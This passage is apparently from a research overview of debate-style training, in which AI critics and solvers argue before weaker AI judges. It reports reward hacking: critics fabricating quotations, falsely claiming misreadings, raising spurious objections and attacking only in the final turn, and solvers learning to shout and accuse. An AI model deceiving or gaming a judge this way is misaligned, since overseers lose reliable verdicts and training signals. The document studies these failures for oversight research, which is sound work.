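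The critics in the two experiments behaved differently, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding by Elasky and colleagues that rebuttals hardly changed verdicts at test time. Under the weakened judge, the trained critic mostly bluffed by making up quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. If the solver can reply, it can expose a bluff, so bluffing should win less often and a correct solution should keep more of its reward. Untrained critics have had no incentive to learn to bluff, so a reply has less to correct.

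That explanation is plausible but untested. The solver's first answer and the judge's attention to the mathematics improved, but the solver's replies were not good examples of careful argument, since it also learned to write in capital letters and accuse the critic of misconduct.

Even a truthful critic may have trouble persuading a judge. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained the critic using known answers. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones reasonably well when they rewarded it for reaching the right verdict itself, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from or changed its verdict too rarely.

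### How good the critic has to be

A concurrent experiment trained an open model, Qwen3-30B, on easier mathematics problems, again with a weaker AI judge. Kenton and colleagues say that accuracy rose while reward hacking worsened. The critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the solver and critic had two turns each, the critic first called the solution correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

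A solver can improve under a judge that rejects most correct solutions, as long as correct solutions still get more reward than wrong ones. If the judge gives correct solutions 20% of its votes and wrong ones 5%, a correct solution still gets four times the reward. If the critic wins every time, as it nearly did in Kenton and colleagues' runs without word limits, the difference disappears and the solver has nothing to learn from. The Qwen experiment is weak evidence on how often this happens, because its main comparison used a single run of each method.

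Arcadia Alignment, a research group, asked whether the critic needs to improve at all. Its 2026 experiment imitated training by selection, leaving the models unchanged. For each of 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open model scored every pair. The researchers then calculated what would happen if the solver drew n of its N solutions at random and kept the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping the solution ranked r, counting up from the worst, is:

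(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the top-scoring one has a 2% chance of being kept when n = 1 and an 18% chance when n = 10. A larger n therefore represents more training pressure.

On the programming problems, stronger selection without a critic raised the judge's score but lowered true accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this, and using the most damaging of ten critiques instead made almost no difference. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's score over several critiques helped considerably, but picking the harshest critique usually did not. Much of the benefit may therefore come from pooling several opinions. A rebuttal helped on programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on formal proofs.

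Kenton and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the critic. In their preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic, so they consider training both roles together essential. The results may differ because selection can only choose among solutions an untrained model already writes, while training can produce new tricks, such as fake approval from the judge, that a fixed critic never learns to answer. Arcadia Alignment also warns that selection within each question cannot reveal tricks that work across questions. Both findings are tentative because Kenton's runs were preliminary and the other study's sample was small.

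One of Arcadia Alignment's examples also shows that a winning critique can contain an error. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point of a tree. In the smallest disputed case, the walker starts in the middle of a line of three points. It takes one step to reach one end and an average of four more to reach the other, five in total. The program's formula gave six. The critic correctly objected to that result but claimed the answer was four, and the judge put the solver's chance of being right at zero. A reward based on the verdict would reinforce the critic's faulty arithmetic along with its correct conclusion.

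### What the trained debaters had to do

Kenton and colleagues' instructions did not require either debater to quote exactly, name a weakness in its own argument, or state a probability. Arcadia Alignment told its critics on programming problems to quote the relevant code, but no software checked the quotations. It also forbade its debaters to concede. The description of the Qwen experiment mentions none of these three requirements.

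An older experiment did use verified quotes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B, to debate questions about stories hidden from the judge. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo further trained on human verdicts. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side, and the debaters did not state their own confidence. Anthropic had also trained debaters against copies of themselves in 2023, but Arnesen and colleagues report that this earlier work found no significant gain in judges' accuracy.

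Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points on 433 questions. The fully trained debaters also quoted 96% more words than they had at the start. Models trained as consultants, with no opponent, quoted 70% less, though that change was barely significant, and training them did not make the judge more accurate. The debaters' replies to each other seem to have contributed little. Across all stages of training, the judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% after reading two consultants who argued opposite sides without seeing each other's speeches.

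In the experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, debaters quoted more because it helped them win before a judge who could not see the story, even though the researchers did not reward quotation directly. Candid self-audits and confidence figures can lose a debater votes. Unless developers rewarded them separately, training would probably weaken them, just as it weakened debaters' adherence to the instruction to be an honest broker. Checking quotations requires only a text to search. In the mathematics debates, software could have caught the critic's invented quotations by comparing them with the problem and the solution, but this would not have caught the quibbles about real and complex numbers.
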